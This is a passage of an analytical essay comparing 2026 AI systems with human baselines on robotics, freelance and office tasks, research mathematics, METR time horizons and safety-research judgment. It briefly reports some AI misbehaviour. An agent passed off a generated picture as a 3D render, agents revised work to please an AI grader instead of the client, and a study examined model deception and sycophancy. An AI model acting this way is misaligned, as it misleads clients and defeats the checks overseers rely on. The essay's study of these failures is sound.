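The specially trained systems are still weak at learning from a few examples. The contest provides 200 human demonstrations of each chore, or about 19.5 hours per chore, and then tests the robots on the same 100 chores with the objects arranged differently. A person who has seen someone load a dishwasher once can usually load a different one. Astra works more like this, because it relies on practice or notes without changing its weights, but it uses a lot of computation to make up for its lack of training.

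Tests on real robots cover much simpler situations. The Shanghai researchers tested their basic model 20 times on each of 12 tabletop tasks in five household settings, including storing objects and preparing food. It succeeded 57.9% of the time, compared with 26.7% for π0.5, a widely used robot model from 2025. They also had a robot make pour-over coffee, which takes about four minutes. When the robot fumbled the paper filter, simply trying again worked 14% of the time at one step and 8% at another. Adding a component that took account of what had just gone wrong raised these rates to 94% and 82%.

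The robot did all this at a table. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, once proposed a test in which a machine must walk into a stranger's house and make a cup of coffee, which includes finding the kitchen, the coffee and the mugs. Neither the tabletop trials nor the simulated homes tested anything close to that. Robots that work steadily mostly do so in factories. One of Figure AI's robots loaded more than 90,000 parts at a BMW plant over 11 months, doing the same job throughout.

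### People at the controls

One reasonable human baseline for a robot's success rate is a person doing the chore with their own hands. Most adults can put away dishes, which needs no experiment to establish, and by that standard robots in 2026 trail people by roughly 50 percentage points, even in simulation.

The other candidate is a person operating the same robot by remote control. People produced the contest's 20,000 demonstrations this way, which shows that all 100 chores can be done with the robot's two arms and simple grippers. The demonstrations don't give a human success rate, because they don't show how many attempts failed. Robot Learning Collective noted that even human operators had a low success rate on some of the most precise steps. A fair test would give a new group of people the robot's camera views, the same time limit and one attempt at each chore. They would probably score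 well below 100%, especially if they had not used the controls before.

This second baseline separates the robot's physical limits from how well it is controlled. If people operating the robot also failed half the time, the main problem would be its grippers. The demonstrations suggest that the robot's body is good enough for the chores, and that most of the AI systems' failures come from poor control.

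### Whether bodily skill counts

Many definitions of AGI cover only mental abilities or work at a computer, so none of the robot results would be relevant to them. These definitions treat a body as equipment, in line with Yudkowsky's view that losing limbs makes a person less powerful but not less intelligent.

One argument for including bodily skill is that much of the brain supports it. Large parts of the cortex process sight, touch and movement, and the cerebellum, best known for coordinating movement, contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons (though it also contributes to language and thought). If AI is being compared with everything a human brain can do, leaving out movement omits much of what the brain evolved for. It also omits the skills Moravec thought would be hardest for machines, so a definition restricted to desk work excludes some of the best evidence against AI having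 human breadth. Stanford HAI adds the practical argument that most of what people need help with happens in physical spaces.

In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, the human operator works by remote control and uses the same body as the AI, which weakens the argument that an AI should be excused from chores because it has no body. The operator's advantage must come from the brain, such as a better sense of what is happening or of how objects will react. Someone who prefers the narrower definition can still reply that controlling a gripper is a specialized skill, like playing the violin, and that general intelligence doesn't require every skill. But clearing a table is a much less specialized skill than playing the violin, since almost everyone can do it.

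Astra's results suggest that the line between bodily and mental skill is not very clear. Astra used the same arms and grippers as the specially trained model on the 14 chores where it did much better, so the hardware can't have caused the trained model's failures there. Some were probably failures to plan or to notice that a step had gone wrong, which every definition of AGI counts as mental.

The problem with vision also remains when the comparison is limited to desk work. An architect's assistant has to read floor plans, and someone in an electrician's office has to check wiring diagrams. A model that loses track of which mug is steaming may make the same kind of mistake with these drawings.

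## Paid work: freelance projects and an office's own tasks

Paid work is a good test of breadth because customers pay for a very wide variety of tasks, rarely describe everything they want, and then either accept the result or send it back. Someone who orders a floor plan won't write down that every room needs a door, but will refuse a plan without one. In optimization terms, the worker has to steer toward an outcome that the customer prefers but has only partly described. Most benchmarks don't test this.

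### 240 freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It contains 240 projects that professionals had already done for pay. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 358 freelancers on the job site Upwork supplied the material, and the researchers kept fewer than half of the 550 projects they started with. The projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and include architecture, product design, animation, audio, data analysis and web apps. The researchers left out physical work, work that needs direct contact with a client (such as tutoring) and work whose results take a long time to judge (such as raising a website's search ranking).

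The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Some very long projects bring the average up to 28.9 hours.

An AI agent gets the client's brief and the input files. Three trained evaluators independently compare its work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as satisfying the brief at least as well. The majority decides, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Scale Labs reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they judged carefully, because even careless evaluators would mostly agree when almost every project fails.

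A second freelancer as good as the original would score below 100% on this test. If they redid every project and the evaluators never called a tie, the second freelancer's work would pass about half the time. Ties count as passes, so the real figure would be higher, but nobody seems to have measured it. The test is also stricter than the market in one respect, because a client in a hurry may accept work slightly worse than the professional's.

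### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The best agent at launch, Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects. The number of projects in the table follows from the percentages.

| System | Automation rate | Projects passed, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 4 |
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
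| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

GPT-5 could do only four of these projects to a professional standard. It scored 57% on the ten mental abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues measured, and 24% by Fourati's harsher average.

Fable 5's score first appeared as 16.1%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, evaluators could judge only 218 of its projects before the US government restricted access to the model, so that score corresponds to 35 passes. Access later resumed, and in July 2026 the Center for AI Safety published a score of 15.8%, which corresponds to 38 passes out of 240 projects. Fable 5 therefore passed three of the remaining 22.

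Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* includes the four newest scores in its benchmark table. Without using its highest effort setting, Fable 5.2 passed more than twice as many projects as its predecessor, Fable 5.1.

Better software and bigger budgets may explain some of the rise since 2025. At launch, an agent could spend at most $30 on a project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a much more generous setup for the July results. The models ran in Claude Code and Codex, two common software development tools, and could also control a mouse and keyboard. Each had a Linux desktop with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a powerful graphics processor if the task needed one. The budget was $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. The $150 limit is not far below the $200 a client paid for the median project.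 The 2025 scores come from the older setup, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the models themselves.

### What the agents got wrong

At launch, Scale Labs found that 45.6% of the failed projects were of amateurish quality and 35.7% were incomplete, such as a video that stopped early. Files were corrupt, empty or in the wrong format in 17.6% of the failures, and parts of the work contradicted each other in 14.8%, such as a house whose design changed between views. Some projects failed in more than one way. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, logos and advertisements, report writing and data collection.

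By July some of the faults were harder to spot. One client wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a marquise-cut stone, which is long and pointed at both ends, in place of its rectangular one. The job required a 3D model and realistic pictures in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring looked much better than those of earlier AI models, but the prongs holding the stone were crude and rounded.

Another client supplied a scanned plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted a floor plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts and realistic renders of a redesigned bathroom. A render is a picture computed from a 3D model, so it shows what the designer has built. GPT-5.5 built a misshapen 3D model with no surface textures. It submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator as the render, so a client who approved the picture would have had no usable design.

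A third project was a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, timed to a recorded voice. The newer models' animations were smoother and matched the voice better, but the Center for AI Safety judged that a client would not have accepted Fable 5's work on any of the three projects.

Long projects were no harder for the agents than short ones. Models finished some digital art and programming in minutes that would take a person hours. But they could not transcribe a piece of music or try out a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. The Center for AI Safety therefore chose not to summarize these results as a time horizon, the length of task a model can complete in half of its attempts.

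### AI judges

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens both sets of files and decides whether a client would accept the agent's work. It set the judge's threshold so that the overall pass rate for four earlier systems matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, whereas human evaluators had passed 6.3% and 8.3%. It overrated both models but still ranked the systems in roughly the right order.

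The Center for AI Safety says this is because the work is hard to judge. To catch the faked bathroom, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect the shapes. An AI that can't use the program well enough to do the job can't check it properly either.

The way the agents worked may have added to the problem. In the July setup, an AI critic reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the agent revised it until the critic was satisfied or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety found that this improved the results. But because the agents were revising toward what an AI reviewer accepts, some of the revisions may have impressed the AI judge without improving the work for a client. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a November review of GPT-6.2 Astra in thezvi, makes a similar complaint that the model is very good at producing what an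 AI grader will like, which may differ from what the user meant. An agent like that has plenty of optimization power but uses it to satisfy the grader instead of the user.

### Epoch AI's own tasks

Epoch AI has tested models on the work of its own staff. The researcher Anson Ho had earlier tried to hand over his tasks to AI, which failed all of them. He predicted that this would change by the end of the decade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) extended the experiment to regular tasks in five categories, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to find the relevant background and use tools, as an employee would. Staff graded the results against a rubric of requirements they would expect a colleague's work to meet.

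In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, the best two of the six models tested, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. The requirements the two models met may also have been the easier ones, in which case they handled less than 65% of the difficulty.

AI now makes basic charts well. Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable one on the first try most of the time, so Epoch has partly automated this step in its daily work. Fable 5.1 did worse at designing a more ambitious graphic. It had many examples of Epoch's style to work from, but it included so much information that the message got lost. Epoch's designer, given the same task, drew a clean, simple chart.

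The most revealing failure came in a pilot experiment, a small trial before a larger study, in which GPT-6 Astra had to test some other AI models. Astra set the limit on how much text each model could produce too low, so 22% of the runs ended before the model had given any answer. A careful researcher who saw so many blank results would suspect the setup, raise the limit and rerun the test. Astra treated the blanks as a key finding about the other models' abilities. Models were good at proposing research directions but much worse at turning them into usable experiments.

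Newer models still fall short of the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's general index of AI capability, and none met that standard.

That verdict partly reflects how Epoch chooses the tasks. It removed the basic chart from the test once Fable 5.1 could make one, so the tasks that remain are those that AI still fails. If Epoch keeps doing this, the best models could keep falling short on the test while taking over more and more of the office's work.

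Hong and colleagues think results like these help explain why AI's economic effects have lagged behind its benchmark scores. Work that is two-thirds right still needs a person to find and fix the mistakes. The economist Philip Trammell makes the related argument that automation has little effect until AI can do most of the tasks in a sequence, and then has a large effect quickly. If he is right, modest effects today are poor evidence that the remaining gap is wide.

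### Why GDPval showed a smaller gap

On OpenAI's GDPval, another test from the fall of 2025, AI looked far closer to professionals than on the Remote Labor Index, where the best agent at the time passed 2.5% of projects. GDPval covers tasks from 44 occupations, and its professionals had 14 years of experience on average. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* reports that raters preferred the work of the leading model, Claude Opus 4.1, to the professional's in 47% of cases. If raters always have to pick a winner, 50% would mean that the two are equally good.

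OpenAI has since made a harder internal version, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that in November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra while producing 22% less text. This result shows progress between models, but not how far either is from a professional.

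One reason for the difference between the two tests is the kind of work. Designing rings, animations and bathrooms requires good vision and control of complicated programs, while much office work consists of text and numbers, which suit language models better.

GDPval's tasks also come with more detailed instructions than freelance clients usually write. They include detailed specifications and reference files, and need little background knowledge that isn't in the prompt. Whoever wrote a detailed brief has already made decisions that a professional would otherwise have to make. Suppose a report involves ten choices with two options each, and only one combination will satisfy the client. Getting it right takes 10 bits of optimization power. If the brief settles seven of the choices, the model needs only 3 bits to produce the same report.

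Epoch's results fit this explanation, since the models did better on clearly defined tasks such as programming and data analysis than on tasks that depended on judgment or on picking up a pattern from examples. Reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra also fit it. According to thezvi, the model can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. Staff at the media company Every tried it on their real writing, design and programming, and none of them switched to it. Several other users were happy with it when a different model gave it well-defined pieces of a larger job.

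A vague request isn't always harder, though. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick describes asking Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. It worked out how to control the lights and wrote six playable games on the first try. Mollick had said very little about what he wanted, but he would have been pleased with thousands of different games, whereas the client with the engagement ring had a specific ring in mind. Vague instructions cause trouble when the customer will accept only a few outcomes and the worker has to guess which.

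Scores also depend on how the work is judged. A floor plan that meets 13 of a client's 20 requirements would score 65% on a rubric like Epoch's. It would score zero under the Remote Labor Index if it lacked something essential, such as doors. When raters only choose which of two plans they prefer, it could win against a professional's plan that was worse.

Changing the scoring rule can also change which model comes first. AA-Briefcase, another test of office work, reports both a rubric score and an Elo rating based on head-to-head comparisons. In Anthropic's published results, Fable 5.2 scores higher than Opus 5.5 on the rubric, 66.1% to 61.2%, but Opus 5.5 has the higher Elo rating, 1800 to 1785.

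Nobody seems to have separated these causes by experiment. A researcher could rewrite half of the Remote Labor Index's briefs in as much detail as GDPval's, leave the rest unchanged, and have the same people judge all the work. The difference in pass rates would show how much the instructions matter.

### Ability, tools or missing information

A model may fail a project because it lacks a skill, a tool or information that the professional had. Tools and information, such as a program or a client's old emails, are usually easier to supply than skill.

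GPT-5.5 had Blender, a widely used 3D program, and still produced a misshapen 3D model, so missing tools can't explain the faked bathroom. The problem may have been operating Blender. Agents use such programs by taking a screenshot, clicking and taking another screenshot, which is among the things they do worst. A human designer would also do badly at first with an unfamiliar program, but most would learn it within a few weeks. An AI model starts each new project with no memory of the last unless its harness saves notes.

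Missing information probably accounts for some failures. A freelancer may have been able to ask the client questions, while the agent had only the brief and the files. But Fable 5.2 passed at least 56 projects that Fable 5.1 had failed, presumably with the same briefs, so a lack of information from the client doesn't explain those failures. Missing information also doesn't explain the failure in Epoch's pilot experiment, where Astra could see that the runs had produced no answers but drew the wrong conclusion.

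So a good part of the gap on paid work has come from a lack of ability, which new models are quickly reducing. Lack of ability could explain a different share of the failures on the 141 projects that Fable 5.2 still failed.

### One worker or many specialists

Very few people could do all of these jobs either. The human work in the Remote Labor Index came from hundreds of freelancers, each working in their own trade. If the projects were spread evenly over the 23 categories, a versatile freelancer with professional skills in three of them could pass about 31 projects, or 13%. Fable 5.2 passed 99, so by this count it already does a wider range of freelance work than almost any single person.

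The objection is a good one if the question is whether AI has the breadth of one human brain. It matters little to a client, who will hire a jewelry designer for the ring and an architect for the bathroom. Epoch's test is somewhat closer to a comparison with one person, since all the tasks belong to one small organization, but even there a designer makes the graphics and researchers plan the experiments.

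Counting projects also leaves out a person's ability to learn a new trade, so a fair comparison with one person would have to allow time for study. All 240 projects would take a full-time worker about three and a half years even at the professionals' speed, so a tester would have to use a sample. The tester could give a well-educated adult ten projects from trades the adult has never practiced, along with the same software the agents had, some tutorials and a few months, though many people would probably still fail the ring project.

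Both tests also leave out much of what people do for a living. Mollick points out that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs, and the Remote Labor Index excludes anything that involves dealing with a client directly. A freelancer whose first design disappoints the client can ask what went wrong and try again, but an agent in this test is graded on the files it submits, with no chance to revise them.

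## Research mathematics and software: where AI matches or exceeds experts

Even the best model still fails on freelance projects more often than it matches the professional, but AI has surpassed professionals in research mathematics. In the second half of 2026, AI systems proved results that the world's best mathematicians had sought for decades, and in one case for more than a century. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that AI has less optimization power than a person, because correct proofs of a famous open problem make up a tiny fraction of the texts a system could write.

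### Thirty-two problems in six months

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, early December 2026) ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months before the post, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in all of 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

Ranking problems by mentions prevents anyone from picking them to suit AI. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) used older lists of open problems, such as the 23 that David Hilbert published around 1900, and called the measure crude. A count gives every problem on the list the same credit, however deep it is, and covers only questions someone has already asked. A mathematician who invents a theory or poses a good new question adds nothing to the count until someone solves a problem with it.

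Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results that people produced over the past decade. djbinder therefore found no support for the suspicion that the AI results would mostly be counterexamples. A single exception disproves a conjecture about all whole numbers, and a computer can look for one by trying an enormous number of cases. Trying cases is not enough for a proof, which has to cover infinitely many.

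Many of the results came out on October 6, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*. The manuscripts included solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems by another ranking. An unreleased model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt to produce a full solution even if the problem was open.

The model therefore solved about 9% of what it tried. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that each solution took, on average, as much computing power as about three hours of reasoning by OpenAI's public models. If the failed attempts took as long, the total was about 32 hours for each problem solved, which is still very little for a question that specialists had failed to answer. OpenAI has not published the failures, so outsiders can't tell whether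 they were spread evenly or concentrated in certain kinds of mathematics.

The human baseline here is the whole profession, which is much harder to beat than one person. The October results also covered areas from algebra and geometry to probability and logic, while most mathematicians do research in only a few of them. So within mathematics, AI is now both broader and stronger than any individual.

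### Multiplying matrices and locating primes

A matrix is a table of numbers. Computers multiply matrices constantly, including every time a language model produces a word. The standard method taught in school for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps, so doubling n multiplies the work by eight. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen showed that two matrices, each cut into four blocks, can be multiplied with seven block multiplications instead of the standard eight. Using the same method to multiply the blocks, and then the smaller blocks within them, lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81.

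Decades of further work brought the exponent down to about 2.37. It cannot go below 2, because the answer contains n² numbers and a computer has to write down each one. Many researchers expected someone to reach 2 eventually. Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that OpenAI's model found a method with an exponent of 9/4 in October, and that in November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no method can do better.

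| Method | Exponent | Extra work when n doubles |
|---|---|---|
| School method | 3 | 8 times |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 7 times |
| Best before October 2026 | about 2.37 | 5.2 times |
| OpenAI, 2026 | 2.25 | 4.8 times |
| What many researchers expected | 2 | 4 times |

The November half is more surprising. A proof that no faster method exists has to rule out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of, whereas anyone can test a fast method by running it. The proof also contradicted what many experts believed. The practical value is small so far, because the exponent only describes what happens with very large matrices. One commentator quoted by thezvi had not found a case where the new method was faster.

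The other result that shows the scale of the change concerns the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics until November. The hypothesis places all the important zeros of the zeta function, the points where it equals zero, on one vertical line. Their positions control how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a region to the right of the line that narrowed higher up. OpenAI's release excluded them from a strip of constant width. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that if a person had done this, "it would be an instant Fields Medal", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

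About six weeks later, Claude and the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge proved the full hypothesis. The proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to the Greek newspaper To Pontiki. A version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, took 17.4 million lines. Anthropic then used Claude to cut this to 76,000 lines, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

### How METR measures a time horizon

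METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a software task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt the tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR averages the times of those who succeed, and for some tasks it relies on experts' estimates instead. It then has the model attempt each task six times and fits a curve of the following kind to the results:

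chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon and k controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, whatever the value of k. Suppose a hypothetical model gets these results:

| Human time for the task | Attempts that succeeded | Curve with h = 4 hours, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 95% | 94% |
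| 1 hour | 78% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 52% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 19% | 20% |

The curve fits closely, so the model's time horizon is four hours. The same curve puts its 80% horizon at one hour. Someone who needs the work to be right four times out of five would need to give this model tasks much shorter than four hours.

The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon means an even chance of success on average across two-hour tasks, not on each one. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

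### From one hour to 27

In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that by November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months means doubling every 4.2 months on average, so progress seems to have sped up, although the change of tasks makes this comparison rough.

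Kinniment and colleagues also compared models with people directly and found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried METR's coding and optimization tasks. The horizon alone could not have shown this, because METR times only the people who finish. Many professionals may never complete a given eight-hour task, so a model that completes half of such tasks could be doing better than most professionals.

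Long horizons are hard to measure. In the version of the test METR introduced in January 2026, 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of those. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that one model's horizon could have been anywhere between 5 and 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, so it needed harder ones.

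A bigger limitation is that METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that this makes them so unlike real work that the results reveal very little. He cites METR's own list of differences: the tasks don't involve other agents, few of them limit resources, and few punish a mistake severely. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when a person judges the whole result instead of a program scoring it.

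Witkin goes too far, because completing a self-contained programming job that takes a professional three days is a real and useful ability. But the 27-hour figure does not apply to jobs in general. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that time horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks.

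### The same measure inside AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks at the company that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting a METR-style curve of success rate against task length to the two October figures puts 50% success at a little over two hours, about a twelfth of the 27 hours on METR's tasks.

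In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for some of OpenAI's tasks being ambiguous or impossible. Time horizons forecast from benchmark scores are 33 to 41 times longer, and he finds that the gap has been widening.

Some of this gap depends on which humans the models are compared with. METR's contractors are new to each project. An expert who already knows the code can be up to ten times faster, according to an estimate that Naam cites. A job that takes a newcomer 20 hours might take an insider two, so the same model could have a horizon of 20 hours by METR's standard and two by the company's. A tenfold difference would explain most of the gap at 50% success, between 27 hours and a little over two. It would not explain all of Naam's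 gap at 80%, because real work seems to contain many short tasks that agents fail for some other reason.

The results also varied a lot by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models for users. These are all jobs at OpenAI, whose staff presumably know how to use the agents well.

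### Why answers that can be checked help

The usual explanation for AI's strength in mathematics and software is that a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI found in April that AI progress had accelerated mainly in these two fields, and connected this with reinforcement learning. In this training, a model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each attempt right or wrong, and the model is adjusted to make successful approaches more likely. A program can mark millions of attempts at a coding exercise by the same standard, but no program can do this for business plans, whose success may take years to become clear.

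Checking also helps after training, because it allows a very large search. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of proving a theorem on each try. With 10,000 independent tries, it is almost certain to succeed at least once, and will succeed about ten times on average. But the extra tries are nearly useless without a proof checker, which can easily pick out the roughly ten correct proofs from the thousands of wrong ones. Taking the best of 10,000 random results adds about 13 bits of optimization power, but only if the system can tell which result is best.

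OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations that describe flowing fluids, was a search of this kind. To Pontiki reports that 10,000 agents worked on it together for 88 hours, and that checking in Lean took another 17 hours. If every agent ran the whole time, the search took about 100 years of continuous work in total. No human team could have organized the same effort, and without a checker, mathematicians would have had a huge number of arguments to read.

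Search explains only part of these results, though. The problems in the October release needed only about three hours of reasoning each, mostly from a single prompt. At the release, only 127 of the 372 solutions came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. The model therefore often had to construct a long, correct argument without an automatic check on the finished proof. It made some mistakes, and OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts, all from the group without Lean proofs. Even so, its training seems to have produced a skill it can use without a checker, at least within mathematics.

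AI doesn't always beat people, even on tasks with a precise score. In July, METR tested models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as little time as possible. METR estimated that people had spent about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1% improvement, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Six models started from a recent record, with up to $10,000 each to spend. Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while two older models made no real progress. At the human rate, $10,000 would have bought an improvement of about 4%. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle but that many were not very original.

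All of those models are older than the ones that matched or beat skilled people on METR's optimization tasks in November. But the contest shows that being able to score an idea is different from knowing which idea to try next. Most of the human hours had gone into ideas that failed, and testing each one required an expensive training run. OpenAI's figure of 25% for the software that runs its models supports the same conclusion, since that software is also fairly easy to test.

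### When nobody can mark the answer

AI safety research is useful for comparison because only some of its problems have a clear score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten faults in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each fault had a score, so an agent could try a remedy and check whether the score improved. The agents reduced all ten faults, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

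This is a real research result against a strong human baseline. But picking the best of many tested methods favors whoever can run the most tests, probably the agents. Someone had also decided beforehand which faults mattered and how to measure them. That is often the harder part of safety research, because a model could learn to do well on the measure while keeping the fault.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better, using experts' labels as the answers. The best model agreed with the labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for people.

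The test has only 92 pairs, so 60% means about 55 agreements. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in 26, and 60% is the best of several models' scores, so it is weak evidence that any model could do the task at all. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026). Two scored close to chance and one below it. Models had become much better at mathematics and programming since August but showed no visible improvement in this kind of judgment.

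A large search is of little use if the judge choosing among its results is unreliable. Suppose a system generates 1,024 research proposals and picks a winner through a ten-round knockout tournament of paired comparisons. If the judge picks the better proposal 60% of the time, the best of the 1,024 has a 0.6¹⁰ chance of winning, or about 0.6%. If the judge is right 77% of the time, the chance is about 7%, and with a perfect checker the best proposal always wins. The first two figures would be higher in practice, because the best proposal would often be compared with an obviously bad one. But the example shows why the method that worked so well for Navier–Stokes can't simply be applied to choosing a research agenda.

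The experts' labels could be wrong, since nobody knows which of these proposals would have led to the most useful research. A model that disagreed with the experts might occasionally have seen something they missed. METR's results weaken this defense of the models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models in November to design new evaluations of AI, and that its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, though the proper standard there is open to dispute.

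Much of a mathematician's work also falls into this category. After the Navier–Stokes proof, 28 Fields Medalists signed an open letter warning that AI companies were using open problems as benchmarks and could close lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have also signed it. These mathematicians value famous problems partly because working on them leads people to new ideas. A proof that nobody learns from settles the question but achieves only part of what they wanted.

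### Separate skills or a general ability

One interpretation is that AI is superhuman in a growing number of separate areas. Companies choose a field where they can check answers, train AI heavily on it until it overtakes the experts, then move on to another. If so, success in mathematics is like Deep Blue's success in chess on a much larger scale, and is a poor guide to how AI will do at managing people or choosing research projects. The lack of improvement on TASTE and the newest models' failures on Epoch's office tasks fit this view.

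The mathematician Daniel Litt argued in an interview with Epoch AI that AI could remain uneven for a long time even within mathematics. He suggested gold at the mathematics Olympiad as a baseline for what the models could solve then, and results since have far exceeded it. They don't refute his prediction of unevenness, since OpenAI has not released its failures, but few people could now do better in any remaining weak areas.

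The other interpretation is that models have a general ability, which good training signals bring out first in fields where work is easy to check, such as mathematics, and later in others. Unlike Deep Blue, the models that do research mathematics also write software and play unfamiliar games. In 2025 METR found that time horizons for visual computer use were growing at a similar rate to those for software, despite being 40 to 100 times shorter. If horizons double every four months, a gap of that size is a delay of roughly two years. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

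The evidence from software favors the second view more than the evidence from research judgment does. OpenAI's work is messy, yet success on its two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. But much of that work involves code, which agents can run and test as they go. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but warned that the estimate relied on tasks that are easy to verify and so may exaggerate the improvement elsewhere.

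Under both interpretations, Claude can now help prove the Riemann hypothesis, while the newest models choose between research proposals about as well as chance. The interpretations differ on whether judgment will improve as a by-product of other training or needs its own training signal. Such a signal would be hard to supply, because even people match the experts' choices only about three-quarters of the time, and the results that could show who was right may take years to arrive.

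## Energy, computation and experience: the brain and the models

People learn to choose good research projects from perhaps a few dozen attempts, using a brain that runs on about 20 watts. Frontier models need far more electricity, computation and text. Yudkowsky measured intelligence as output per resource, and by that measure the extra resources count against the models even where their results are better. They also matter to someone who cares only about results if they are likely to run out, or if adding more would not produce the skills the models lack.

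### How much computing the brain does

The best-known estimate comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020). Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how much computing power would be enough to do any mental task a brain can do, given the right software. He counted in floating-point operations, each a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers.

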